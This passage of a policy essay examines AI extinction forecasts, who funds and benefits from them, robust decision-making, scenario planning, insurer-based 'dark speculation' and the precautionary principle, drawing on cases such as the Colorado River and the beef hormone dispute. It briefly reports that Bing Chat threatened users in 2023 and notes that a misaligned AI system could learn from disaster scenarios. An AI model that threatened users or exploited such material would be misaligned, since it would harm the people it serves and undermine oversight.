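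A forecast of extinction cannot fulfil itself in this way, since people who believe it have every reason to prevent it. Véliz objects that these forecasts work as a trump card, ending arguments that people ought to have. She cites philosophers who have suggested that the danger could justify total surveillance, and who in her view neglect how murderous totalitarian states have been. She also borrows a comparison from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who said that when a murderer predicts that his victim will soon be dead, the thing to do is rescue the victim, not debate the prediction. By the same reasoning, when staff at an AI company give odds on a disaster that their own product might cause, the useful question is what the company will do about it.

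But most of the predictions that trouble Véliz contain no probability. Nigel Warburton, in *When tech bros predict the future, boo loudly*, applies her argument to a speech in which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told University of Arizona graduates that AI would become part of how work is done. If a government gave up explicit forecasts, people could still make predictions like this. Schmidt's audience booed him, so even a confident prediction from a powerful man does not always make people accept it.

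Véliz also finds it hard to avoid predicting. She tells Green that machines smarter than people are very far away, which is a forecast with no date or probability. Her advice to focus on preparing instead of predicting still requires someone to choose what to prepare for. Cohen complains that her remedy of ignoring the prophets amounts to opting out of society, which does little to help people, such as conservationists, who are trying to prevent a future they fear.

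### Who makes AI forecasts, and who pays

The most widely heard forecasts come from people whose companies build AI. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026), Elon Musk said chatbots would become smarter than humans in 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected fully autonomous AIs to join the workforce that year. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted AI would be writing 90% of all software code by the end of the year. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, drew wide attention by putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

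Research institutes and forecasting sites get much of their money from donors in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and takes a strong interest in the risk of extinction. A 2026 post on the movement's forum, *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, puts the movement's total spending on forecasting at nearly $100 million. According to the post, the Forecasting Research Institute has received tens of millions of dollars, and Metaculus receives millions a year. Kalshi and Polymarket, commercial sites where people bet on future events, have each raised billions from investors, but much of their trading is on sport and the price of bitcoin.

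These funders are not neutral, even though they do not profit from AI sales as a developer does. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people already worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, and that people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to study it. They add that in parts of the AI safety community, a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. Averaging many estimates would not remove a bias that most forecasters share. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of this community led by Shazeda Ahmed at Princeton, which describes "cohesive, interwoven social structures of knowledge-production and community-building". They think it helps explain why forecasting became central to how the community forms its beliefs, while most scientists rely on practices such as peer review.

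The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median estimate about an eighth of the AI experts', so shared concern cannot fully explain the numbers. Both groups' estimates might still be too high.

### Do AI companies gain from alarm?

Some critics believe that frightening forecasts help AI companies as much as exciting ones do. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, attributes the extinction story to the AI industry itself. Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, finds it ridiculous that an executive whose company is about to go public can change the world's conversation with one alarming remark. She thinks such warnings make AI look more powerful than it is. Harford adds that they distract from other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics. Legal restrictions on who may build powerful AI could also protect the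 firms that already do.

Several AI companies have opposed the laws that people alarmed about AI want, which would be surprising if alarm served the industry as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are themselves critics of SB 1047, say that some of its opponents were self-interested companies. Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* describes a network of political fundraising groups called Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. AI safety advocates fund a rival group. At least part of the industry therefore treats alarm as a threat to its business. Alarm could still benefit a particular company that wants customers and officials to see it as the careful one.

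The theory is also too flexible. Exciting forecasts sell products, frightening ones advertise the technology's power, and reassuring ones keep regulators away. Every forecast benefits some company, so knowing who benefits doesn't show which forecast is right. Comparing forecasts with events is more informative. In January 2026 the Centre judged that the forecasts by Musk, Altman and Amodei had all missed their date, and overestimating progress suits people selling AI. But the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replying to the post about funding, said that most forecasters were substantially underestimating progress in AI's abilities. A government that had dismissed the executives as salesmen and relied on independent forecasters would have underestimated that progress too.

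### Do forecasters have much influence?

The funding post was written by a forecaster once ranked first on Manifold, a prediction site, who has some reason to want people to value forecasting. The post nonetheless concludes that forecasting has produced no tangible results and survives because it is a fun part of the movement's culture. It contrasts forecasting with charities that can count the lives they save, and argues that if forecasts were useful, more money would go to teams answering important questions and less to building new platforms. *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, another post on the same forum, similarly complains that the movement's own organisations read forecasts and enter tournaments but seldom change their decisions as a result.

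If these insiders are right, the fear that forecasts give forecasters control over policy looks exaggerated. The institute's chief executive only partly disagreed with them. He accepted that the research has major flaws, but said that forecasts of AI timelines and risk had strongly affected people's careers and the wider debate about AI, and that the institute advises government agencies and leading AI companies. The two views can both be true, because forecasters may already help to set the agenda, by influencing what people discuss and work on, while having little say in what a legislature does.

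His evidence for influence on particular decisions was mostly confidential, and the institute had shared the details mainly with its funders. The post included an offer to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the evidence. Anyone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's principle should worry more about this secrecy than about a published p(doom), because citizens can dispute the tournament's 3% and 0.38% but cannot examine a forecast that an agency or company received in private.

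## Robust decision-making and scenario planning

Some researchers who study decisions, many of them connected with RAND, an American policy research institute, use plenty of numbers without starting from a forecast. They begin with the policies a government might adopt and look for the conditions in which each would fail. Lempert (2025) describes the aim in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* as reaching better decisions without first having to make better predictions. Defenders of forecasts often write as if vague language were the only alternative.

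### Starting from the policy

RAND researchers call the usual approach "predict-then-act", in which experts agree on the most likely future and officials choose the best policy for it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, accept that it works when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise people argue about the projections and do nothing, or they choose a policy that fails when the future turns out differently. During a dispute over whether to attach probabilities to emissions scenarios, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) warned in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* that decision-makers find expert probabilities most credible when they fit the decision-makers' own values and priorities. If so, publishing a probability mainly strengthens the position of people who already agreed with it.

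Robust decision-making means choosing policies that do acceptably well across many possible futures instead of best in the likeliest one. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The people with a stake in the decision list their goals, the policies they could adopt, the things they are unsure about and the measures by which they will judge success. Analysts build or borrow a computer model that connects these.
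2. Analysts run each policy through the model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the combinations of conditions in which a policy fails.
4. The participants compare the policies' weaknesses and costs.
5. They revise the policies to remove the worst weaknesses and run the model again, until they settle on one.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, went through these steps with RAND in 2007. Its 2005 plan called for 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases, each with its own assumptions about the climate, the cost of imported water and the agency's ability to carry out its projects. In about 120 cases, total costs were at least 20% above the original estimate, which the agency counted as a failure. Only three of six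 uncertain factors explained the failures, and only when they occurred together: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it seeping into the aquifers, and a larger climate effect on imported water than the planners expected.

The agency now knew which kind of future to prepare for. In one version of the plan, it would take the same early actions but compare projected supply and demand every five years, and act if the gap passed a set threshold. This change alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency also chose to recycle more water early on and to store more from wet years, which cut them to 25. The threshold is an example of a trigger, an observable event or test result, agreed in advance, that sets off a policy response.

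According to Lempert and colleagues, the agency won support for the new plan even from customers who doubted climate change. They are describing their own project, but the account is plausible, since nobody had to accept a climate forecast to see what would break the old plan. The analysts picked the 200 cases to cover the range of possibilities and did not claim to know how likely each one was, so the 120 failures don't mean a 60% chance of failure.

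### What someone would have to believe

Analysts usually reintroduce probabilities at the end of a robust decision-making analysis, when they calculate the probability at which one policy starts to outperform another.

In 2007, as Congress debated renewing the federal terrorism insurance programme, RAND used robust decision-making to examine whether renewal would cost taxpayers money. Insurers had stopped covering commercial property against terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2002 Congress promised that the federal government would share very large losses. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that two mattered most. One was the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses, for which RAND used a commercial risk firm's estimate as its reference point. The other was the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to pay. The programme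 saved taxpayers money over a wide range of assumptions about both.

The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had reached the opposite conclusion. They assumed that Congress would give uninsured owners nothing after a large attack, and almost any other assumption would have reversed the result. The official estimates therefore relied on an implicit forecast of politicians' behaviour that many people found unrealistic. Congress renewed the programme. RAND says its analysis played a significant part in the debate, though this is again its own account.

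The result is a break-even calculation with two unknowns instead of one. A legislator can use it to see which beliefs favour the programme without declaring their own. This partly answers the complaint that leaving out probabilities lets insiders hide their assumptions.

### Choosing the futures and choosing the answer

Analysts can also compare policies without probabilities, for example by their regret. A policy's regret is the gap between what it loses in a given future and what the best available policy would have lost there. Under the minimax-regret rule, a government picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

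The figures below are invented. They show losses in billions of dollars for three AI policies if AI progress is slow, medium, fast or extreme. Regret is in brackets.

| Policy | Slow | Medium | Fast | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 (0) | 40 (20) | 400 (340) | 4,000 (3,700) |
| Reporting duty with a trigger | 5 (5) | 20 (0) | 120 (60) | 1,200 (900) |
| Licensing | 80 (80) | 50 (30) | 60 (0) | 300 (0) |

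If a legislature considers only the slow future, it should choose no rule, which has no regret there. If it considers the first three futures, the largest regrets are 340 for no rule, 60 for the reporting duty and 80 for licensing, so it should choose the reporting duty. If it adds the extreme future, the largest regrets become 3,700, 900 and 80, so it should choose licensing. Whoever chooses the futures can therefore determine the policy without anyone stating a probability. The method gives full weight to every listed future, even one that hardly anyone believes in, and ignores the rest. Developers who oppose licensing would want the committee to call the extreme future implausible, while safety campaigners would want it on the list.

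A group can also change the result by adding a policy to the list, even if that policy isn't chosen. Suppose the committee considers only the first three futures, and a campaign group persuades it to add a moratorium, with losses of 300, 200 and 10. The moratorium has a largest regret of 300, so it loses. But its loss of only 10 in the fast future raises the reporting duty's regret there from 60 to 110. Licensing, whose largest regret is still 80, now wins.

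Companies could influence the loss figures. If licensing cost $55 billion in the slow future instead of $80 billion, it would beat the reporting duty in a comparison of the original three policies across the first three futures. The firms that would need licences know the most about that cost, and they benefit from a high estimate.

Whether licensing is the better choice depends on *q*, the probability of the extreme future. Suppose the other three futures are equally likely if it does not happen. Licensing then costs an average of $15 billion more than the reporting duty in the three milder futures but saves $900 billion in the extreme one. Its expected loss is lower when 900*q* > 15(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above about 1.6%. A committee that thinks the chance is one in a thousand would expect a lower loss from the reporting duty, but the regret rule would still select licensing.

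Practitioners of robust decision-making know about these problems, and minimax regret is only one of several criteria they use. Minimising the worst loss would favour licensing even with just the first three futures, because its worst loss there is 80, against 120 for the reporting duty. RAND's analysts often look for the policy whose regret stays below a set limit in the widest range of futures. No criterion is best for every problem, so the people who set up the analysis must choose that too. When researchers applied several versions of the approach to water supply in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina, they got substantially different plans. Serious studies also use far more than four futures and usually show the trade-offs instead of naming a single best policy.

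In their 2004 essay, Lempert and colleagues concede that analysts make subjective choices about which models, ranges and policies to include, and that their sense of what is politically possible may affect which policies they test. They advise reviewers to ask which plausible models and alternatives the analysts left out. Usually only someone who can rerun the model can answer that question, though anyone can ask it.

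### Triggers and if-then commitments

With an adaptive plan, a government decides what to do now, which indicators to watch, and what to do if one passes a set threshold. In 1976, before a mass vaccination against swine flu, US health officials faced a similar question about what would make them change course. The if-then commitments in several AI companies' safety frameworks apply the same idea.

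*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) discusses a commitment described by the writer Holden Karnofsky to shut down an AI model if it showed it could stand in for a human expert in chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky worries that any terrorist with access to such a model would have an expert adviser. Carpenter and colleagues add an example for governments. If a user asked an AI system for cheap, lethal substances made from readily available materials, security agencies would check laboratories that held those materials and consider warning public transport.

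In the RAND study of AI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues argue that different policies need different triggers. Security rules should take effect when a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, because its commercial release could be too late. Support for displaced workers can begin once job losses are measurable, although governments need years beforehand to build the retraining schemes and benefit systems. Spending on research and technical expertise should not depend on a trigger, since it is useful however fast AI develops.

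They also suggest events that should make planners drop the assumption of slow progress, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects unaided or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Outsiders can test for the first, but the best evidence on the second is in the developers' internal records. A government that relied on the second would need the companies to tell it when that had happened.

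The Inland Empire agency had an easier task because no interested party could change the rainfall. But the companies that run most AI tests would lose money if a result triggered a stricter rule. A regulator can reduce this conflict of interest by paying independent evaluators who have access to unreleased models, as Sarma and colleagues recommend.

Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic "trip wires." AI systems have already passed professional exams and outgrown benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people dispute what crossing them means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues therefore want officials to treat such events as a reason to reassess.

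That advice is sensible, but it affects who has influence. When a legislature writes an automatic trigger into law, it settles much of the argument in advance, possibly before anyone knows which company the rule will affect first. If officials reassess only after a model crosses the threshold, the argument starts again when the company that built the model has the most reason to lobby. Sarma and colleagues also admit that on the shortest timelines there may be too little time to watch for evidence and then respond.

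### Scenario planning

Scenario planning is older than robust decision-making and does not need a computer. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell made it famous in the early 1970s, under the French planner Pierre Wack. Wack's team first separated developments that were already on their way from those that were uncertain. Wack compared the first kind to heavy monsoon rain in the upper Ganges, which is sure to cause floods downstream within days. The team then wrote a few consistent stories about how the uncertain developments might turn out, and worked through them with Shell's managers.

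Wack argued that several oil-exporting countries already earned more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to keep raising output to meet the world's growing demand. To expect cheap oil to continue, managers would have had to believe in several unlikely developments at once. When oil prices rose steeply at the end of 1973, Shell's managers had already thought about such a crisis. The best-known accounts of how much this helped come from Shell's own planners.

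The scenarios had no probabilities, but Wack clearly thought the end of cheap oil was likely. Planners also have a practical reason to leave out probabilities, since people can then start with the scenario they find most natural and move on to the uncomfortable ones without first conceding that their opponents' view is more likely.

Governments and research groups now write scenarios about AI. Shortly before the 2023 Bletchley summit, the UK Government Office for Science published five for 2030, including one called "AI Disappoints". Sarma and colleagues recommend using even quantitative forecasts as scenarios. They propose that governments prepare for rapid AI progress the way defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without agreeing on how likely it is. Officials would still have to choose which scenarios to fund preparations for, as they would with the OECD's four.

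A single detailed scenario can also work like a forecast. *AI 2027*, a 2025 story by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes superhuman AI arriving within a few years. Sarma and colleagues count it among the aggressive timeline forecasts. Writers who tell such stories well gain influence over what officials worry about, and readers may remember the plot better than the uncertainty around it.

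Who takes part also affects the result. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Policy Delphi on EU rules for AI. In a Policy Delphi, experts answer successive questionnaires without knowing who else is taking part. The aim is to map their disagreements, and they don't have to agree on a forecast. The researchers invited 203 experts in 2024, and 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds. Most were academics, officials or staff of think tanks and campaign groups. People from industry were also invited, but only two took part in the first round and one in the second.

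In the first round, 55% of the panel chose the concentration of power as a risk to democratic societies, more than chose any other risk. Several participants said they worried more about AI's effects in the near and medium term than about human extinction. A panel drawn from the big developers might have answered differently. The exercise gave a voice to professionals who already follow AI policy. They wanted more citizen participation in AI policy but thought it less likely to happen than other changes.

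### Dark speculation and the insurers

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies regulation, and co-authors propose a process called dark speculation, which keeps both scenarios and probabilities but has different people produce them. An agency, which could be a government office, an insurer or a non-profit, writes a detailed story about a catastrophe that has never happened. Independent underwriters, who assess and price risks for insurers, then estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost. The agency combines their estimates with those for disasters that have occurred, publishes the story and the new totals, and repeats the process with another story.

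Carpenter and colleagues designed the process to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than what has already happened. In their model, a type of catastrophe happens λ times a year on average and causes an average loss of ξ, so the expected yearly loss is λξ. An analyst who never speculates counts only a fraction π of that loss, underestimating it by (1 − π)λξ. If the catastrophe happens once every 50 years on average and costs $50 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, and an analyst with a π of 0.3 would miss $700 million of it.

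The calculation is only as accurate as the underwriters' estimates of λ and ξ. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors and acknowledge that no one can check the estimates until a catastrophe happens, but they assume that the errors in the loss estimates average out to zero. That assumption could fail if underwriters who have all read the same alarming articles make the same mistake.

Separating the writer from the underwriter should help with alarm in particular, because a sceptical underwriter can put the yearly probability of a terrifying story close to zero. Carpenter and colleagues also consider underwriters who are as frightened as the writer. Their inflated estimates could push the total past the point at which a regulator would ban or delay a technology. This is more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance them.

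Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a process for AI modelled on a yearly exercise that the US Treasury runs under the terrorism insurance programme. The Treasury's 2026 scenario has terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Insurers must estimate the total losses and how they would divide them with the government. Participation has been compulsory since 2017, except for insurers with less than $10 million of relevant premiums, and at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. The estimated losses from one imagined attack on nuclear power plants came to more than $240 billion. The programme spends $4 million to $7 million a year.

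As they describe it, the Treasury asks insurers how much an attack would cost but not how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues have added the probabilities. The exercise is therefore good evidence that insurers can estimate the damage from an invented event, because they know what buildings, wages and medical claims cost, but much weaker evidence that they could judge the odds of an AI disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody has comparable past cases applies to underwriters as much as to other forecasters. The AI version would also have to cover disasters that spread between systems around the world, which the authors recognise as their greatest challenge.

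Under this scheme, scenario writers and insurers would gain some influence. The authors see an advantage in people who estimate risks for a living "with money on the line", but an underwriter has no money at stake on a disaster that nobody insures. The public might also be unable to tell who had been accurate. The Treasury receives insurers' answers in aggregated, anonymised form, so a similar system for AI would not build up a track record for any one insurer. The 2025 paper adds that some scenarios might have to stay secret because criminals or a misaligned AI system could learn from them.

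### Who gained a say on the Colorado River

The Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people in seven US states, has one of the longest records of planning without agreed probabilities. The US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs its largest dams, began exploring these methods in a 2012 study, according to *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022). With RAND's help, that study tested the river's management in 23,508 possible futures. The Bureau then used the approach to prepare operating rules from 2027 for the two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead.

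Earlier studies often reported the percentage of simulated river flows in which Lake Powell fell too low to generate electricity. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains that such percentages have limits when uncertainty is deep, because they depend on which flows analysts simulate and scientists do not agree on the best way to represent future supply. Callihan's *Using RiverWare and Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty Analyses* describes testing each option for the final environmental review against 400 sequences of river flow to find the conditions in which it holds up or fails.

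The Bureau also opened the modelling to outsiders. It worked with the University of Colorado and a company called Virga Labs to build a website where users can design their own reservoir rules and compare them with hundreds of others. Martin (2024) describes one of the website's aims as letting everyone explore strategies "on an equal basis". Between March and October 2024, the Bureau held more than 60 meetings with states, Native American tribes and other groups about their proposals.

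Some of those groups gained influence over the agenda. Western Resource Advocates (2026), a conservation organisation, reports that one of the five options in the Bureau's draft was based on a proposal from non-governmental organisations. The Bureau developed another with input from tribes and the hydropower sector. It is hard to know how much the method contributed, because federal law already required the Bureau to consider alternatives and invite public comment.

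The method did not settle the dispute between the states. Colorado Politics' *Post 2026 Operating Guidelines* reports that they had failed to reach a consensus two months before the draft appeared. American Rivers' *The Colorado River* (2026) notes that one option touches on competing interpretations of the 1922 agreement that divides the water, and depends heavily on broad agreement among the states and other parties. A conservation group could now submit a well-tested proposal to the Bureau, but the states kept the legal claims they could use to resist it. Federal officials kept the final decision, due before October 2026, and controlled the river model, the flows it used and the list of options.

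All this took years of skilled work. Zeff (2024) credits the wide acceptance of the models to a working group of states, tribes, cities, consultants and academics that began in 2010. The Bureau describes the website as the result of decades of research and development, and it ran a series of technical training sessions for participants, the sixth in November 2023. The Inland Empire agency relied on RAND to build its model. Many public bodies cannot afford that, and a small campaign group or tribe without its own modellers depends on an agency willing to share its tools and teach people to use them.

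In 2004 Lempert and colleagues thought that predict-then-act was probably more useful where science can set firm limits on a problem, partly because it needs less computing. AI is far from meeting that condition, but it also lacks anything like the Colorado River model, which rests on a century of measured flows and which all sides can run themselves. To build a similar model for AI, a regulator would need information about unreleased systems, and it would have to get that from the companies it was considering regulating.

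## Precaution and the burden of proof

A regulator that cannot get this information still has to decide what companies may do in the meantime. The law sets a default that applies if nobody proves anything. In most countries, a company may release a new AI model unless a law prevents it, while a drug company may not sell a new medicine until it has convinced a regulator that the medicine is safe. Because the default stays in place during a deadlock, people who want influence have good reason to fight over what it is and over who bears the burden of proof, the duty to supply evidence for departing from it.

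A burden of proof also needs a standard for how sure officials must be before they act. Suppose a needless rule would do damage *C*, and lacking a needed rule would do damage *H*. If the probability that the danger is real is *p*, the rule reduces expected damage when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*). A legislature that waits for 95% certainty is therefore acting as though a needless rule were 19 times as bad as lacking a needed one, while a legislature that acts on a 1% suspicion is treating the lack of a needed rule as at least 99 times as bad as a needless one. Legislators who argue about whether there is "enough evidence" seldom say which ratio they are assuming.

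### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for setting the default, but it has no universally accepted definition (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2015). In its weak form, uncertainty does not justify inaction. Governments agreed to this in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which covers threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage and requires only cost-effective measures. In its strong form, anyone proposing a risky activity must show that it is safe. A group of environmentalists adopted this version in the Wingspread Declaration of 1998. Delegates to a 1994 conference on the seas went further and declared that, if the worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about an activity's safety is sufficient to stop it.

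*Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out the EU's official position. Officials must first identify a possible harm and obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as they can. If scientists cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty, politicians may still act. The European Commission wrote that the absence of "a quantitative evaluation of the probability" of harm should not justify inaction, and called the choice of an acceptable risk "eminently political". Any measure must be proportionate, treat similar cases alike, take account of costs and benefits, and stay open to review as the science develops.

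The Commission was more cautious about the burden of proof and refused to adopt a general rule that producers must prove their products safe. EU law already required this proof before sale for medicines, pesticides and food additives. For most other products, consumers and their associations must demonstrate the danger, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, but officials may shift the burden to a producer in a particular case. The environmental news site edie reported in *EC defends precautionary principle but puts brakes on its unfettered use* that the refusal caused anger, while the American Chamber of Commerce in Brussels welcomed the document.

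### The case for acting early

Defenders of precaution start from irreversible harms. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein accepts that regulators who know little about the size or likelihood of such a harm should pay to keep the option of preventing it later.

In a hypothetical case, a company wants to publish an AI model for anyone to download, and nobody could recall the copies afterward. The model is worth $20 billion to its users, including $1 billion in the first year. It also has a probability *p* of causing $100 billion of damage, and a year of testing would reveal whether it will. In billions of dollars, publishing now has an expected value of 20 − 100*p*. Waiting a year and publishing only if the model proves safe has an expected value of 19(1 − *p*). Waiting is better when *p* is above about 1.2%, while a permanent ban beats immediate publication only when *p* is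 above 20%. A temporary hold therefore needs much weaker evidence of danger than a ban, provided the testing answers the question.

Defenders also argue that evidence often arrives too late. The European Commission pointed out that some harms appear ten or twenty years after exposure, but people can reduce them only at the time of exposure. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway on early research into global warming and the ozone hole. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the predictions led them to look for it.

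The third argument is that producers control the data. In early 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on its cause. They also quote legal advice warning companies not to put dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. If the law does not require companies to record dangers, the evidence critics need may never exist.

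### Risks on every side

Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak form of the principle, which he thinks is useful against self-interested groups that demand unambiguous proof of harm. He objects to the strong form, arguing that it gives no guidance because doing nothing is also risky. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. A regulator that delays a medicine for more testing protects people from its side effects but also leaves some of them without a treatment they need.

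Sunstein argues that many people find the principle helpful because they look at only some of the risks. People worry more about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than about less memorable ones, such as heatwaves. They also focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect its probability, and they mind losing what they have more than missing a gain. In practice, then, people apply the principle to whichever risk is most vivid, so anyone who can make a danger vivid, including a campaigner, a journalist or a rival company, gains influence over what governments restrict.

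Sunstein's objection does not quite show that the strong principle is empty, because the Wingspread version puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity and so favours the status quo in disputes over something new. His examples show that the status quo can be deadly too. A government cannot weigh nuclear power against coal without some idea of how likely each is to kill people, so his objection is partly an argument for estimating likelihoods.

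People who share Cass Sunstein's worry that vivid dangers distort judgment can also underrate real ones. *America's Laws of Fear*, a hostile review of his later book on the subject, cites more than 60,000 American deaths a year from industrial toxins and accuses him of siding with industry. A contributor to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues for precaution about AI and describes a widely held view that precaution may be justified when a new technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe. That argument depends on an implicit forecast that the risk is more than trivial.

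### Hormones in beef

Growth hormones make cattle grow faster on less feed, and American regulators have allowed them since the 1950s. In the 1970s Europeans heard reports of illegal hormone use in French veal and of hormonal irregularities among Italian adolescents. *Implications of the hormone controversy for international food safety standards*, in Resources, reports that American agencies studied a possible link with early sexual development and found no proof of one. European governments decided in 1985 to phase out hormones for growth, and they fully applied the ban to imported meat from January 1989.

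The United States challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules require a country to support food safety measures with a risk assessment. The assessment could rest on unquantified evidence, which made the burden of proof lighter. In 1997 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had not met this requirement, and also that the ban discriminated against imports or was a disguised restriction on trade. Appeal judges upheld the first finding in 1998 but rejected the second. The United States then imposed 100% tariffs on European goods worth $116.8 million a year, according to USTR's *Measures concerning meat and meat products (hormones)*.

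WTO rules also let a country restrict a product provisionally while it seeks better evidence. In 2003 the EU banned one beef hormone permanently and five others provisionally. All six bans were still in force in January 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*. The European Commission had argued in 2000 that how long a provisional measure lasts depends on the progress of science, not on a fixed deadline. When the default is restriction, a government can therefore keep citing incomplete science to justify a ban, just as an industry can keep citing it to oppose one when the default is to allow the product.

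Many Americans believe that the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef was meant to protect European farmers. The Congressional Research Service found some support for this. Europe had large beef surpluses that were expensive to store, and many cattle producers backed the ban partly because they feared cheaper American beef. But the ban also applied to European farmers. CEPR (1999), a Washington think tank, claimed that "everyone agrees" the ban was designed to protect consumers, which overlooks the American complaint. After 2009 the EU let in a duty-free quota of hormone-free beef, and the American industry complained that Australia, Uruguay and Argentina had filled it. The ban therefore did not keep out foreign beef in general, although the EU had conceded the quota to get rid of American tariffs.

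The motives are hard to separate because each strengthened the other. Mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle that can spread to people, frightened Europeans in the 1990s, and many producers then feared anything that might give shoppers another reason to avoid meat. Probably consumers' fears started the ban and producers' support helped to keep it. *European Union halts imports of Brazilian goods including beef* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the EU suspended imports of Brazilian beef in September 2026 over antibiotic use in livestock. European farmers celebrated, as McCullough reports in *EU bans Brazilian beef*, but this does not show that the health concern was false.

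A stated probability would have narrowed the hormone dispute. If European scientists had published even a rough upper limit on the extra cancers from eating treated beef, voters could have asked whether avoiding them was worth the higher prices and the tariffs. American officials, who said that hormones in treated beef had no physiological significance for people, could have challenged a specific estimate. The EU could still have kept the ban on grounds of animal welfare and meat quality, which it also cited.

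### Is Europe more cautious than America?

*The Politics of Precaution*, by the American political scientist David Vogel, argues that the United States tended to have stricter rules on health and environmental risks than Europe until around 1990, and that Europe tended to have the stricter rules afterwards. On this account, the contrast that the hormone case suggests, between a cautious Europe and a permissive America, has not always held. Vogel explains the change mainly by shifts in public pressure, in the preferences of those in office and in the evidence that officials on each side required.

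In a 2002 comparison that Sunstein cites, Jonathan Wiener and Michael Rogers found a more mixed pattern across particular risks. Europe was more precautionary about hormones in beef, but the United States was more precautionary about mad cow disease in both beef and blood donations. Sunstein adds that American law was stricter than Swedish law on workplace dangers, and concludes that nobody can sensibly rank countries by how precautionary they are.

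Both accounts could be right, since an average can shift while individual risks go the other way. Wiener and Rogers's examples matter more for the question of influence. Europe officially adopted the precautionary principle, but that did not determine which risks its governments treated strictly, so groups that can get a particular risk onto the agenda keep that influence even under a general principle.

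### "Evidence first" in AI policy

Many people in AI policy want the opposite default, in which anyone who wants to restrict AI must first show that it does harm. American regulators of workplace chemicals have had a similar burden since the Supreme Court's 1980 decision on benzene. Casper and colleagues collect several examples from AI. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the dangers it adds to those of existing computer systems. Newsom also appealed to empirical evidence in his message vetoing SB 1047. In the same year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that evidence of risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse or otherwise commit them heavily.

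Narayanan and Kapoor base this asymmetry on their principle about limits on freedom. In a note to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they use it to explain why they examine only the reasons forecasters might overestimate extinction risk. They argue that people who use high estimates to justify restrictions must answer the charge of bias, and that anyone who used low estimates to do so would face the same scrutiny. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible.

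That last condition requires a policy to be worth having even if the risk is negligible, so a person certain of AI's safety would also support it. This excludes every measure that is worthwhile only if the probability of harm exceeds some threshold, however low. One reader asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether policies should also do good if the risk is high. The strong precautionary principle has the opposite defect, because it restricts an activity as though the danger were likely. Both sides avoid stating a probability, but each chooses a default that suits one end of the range.

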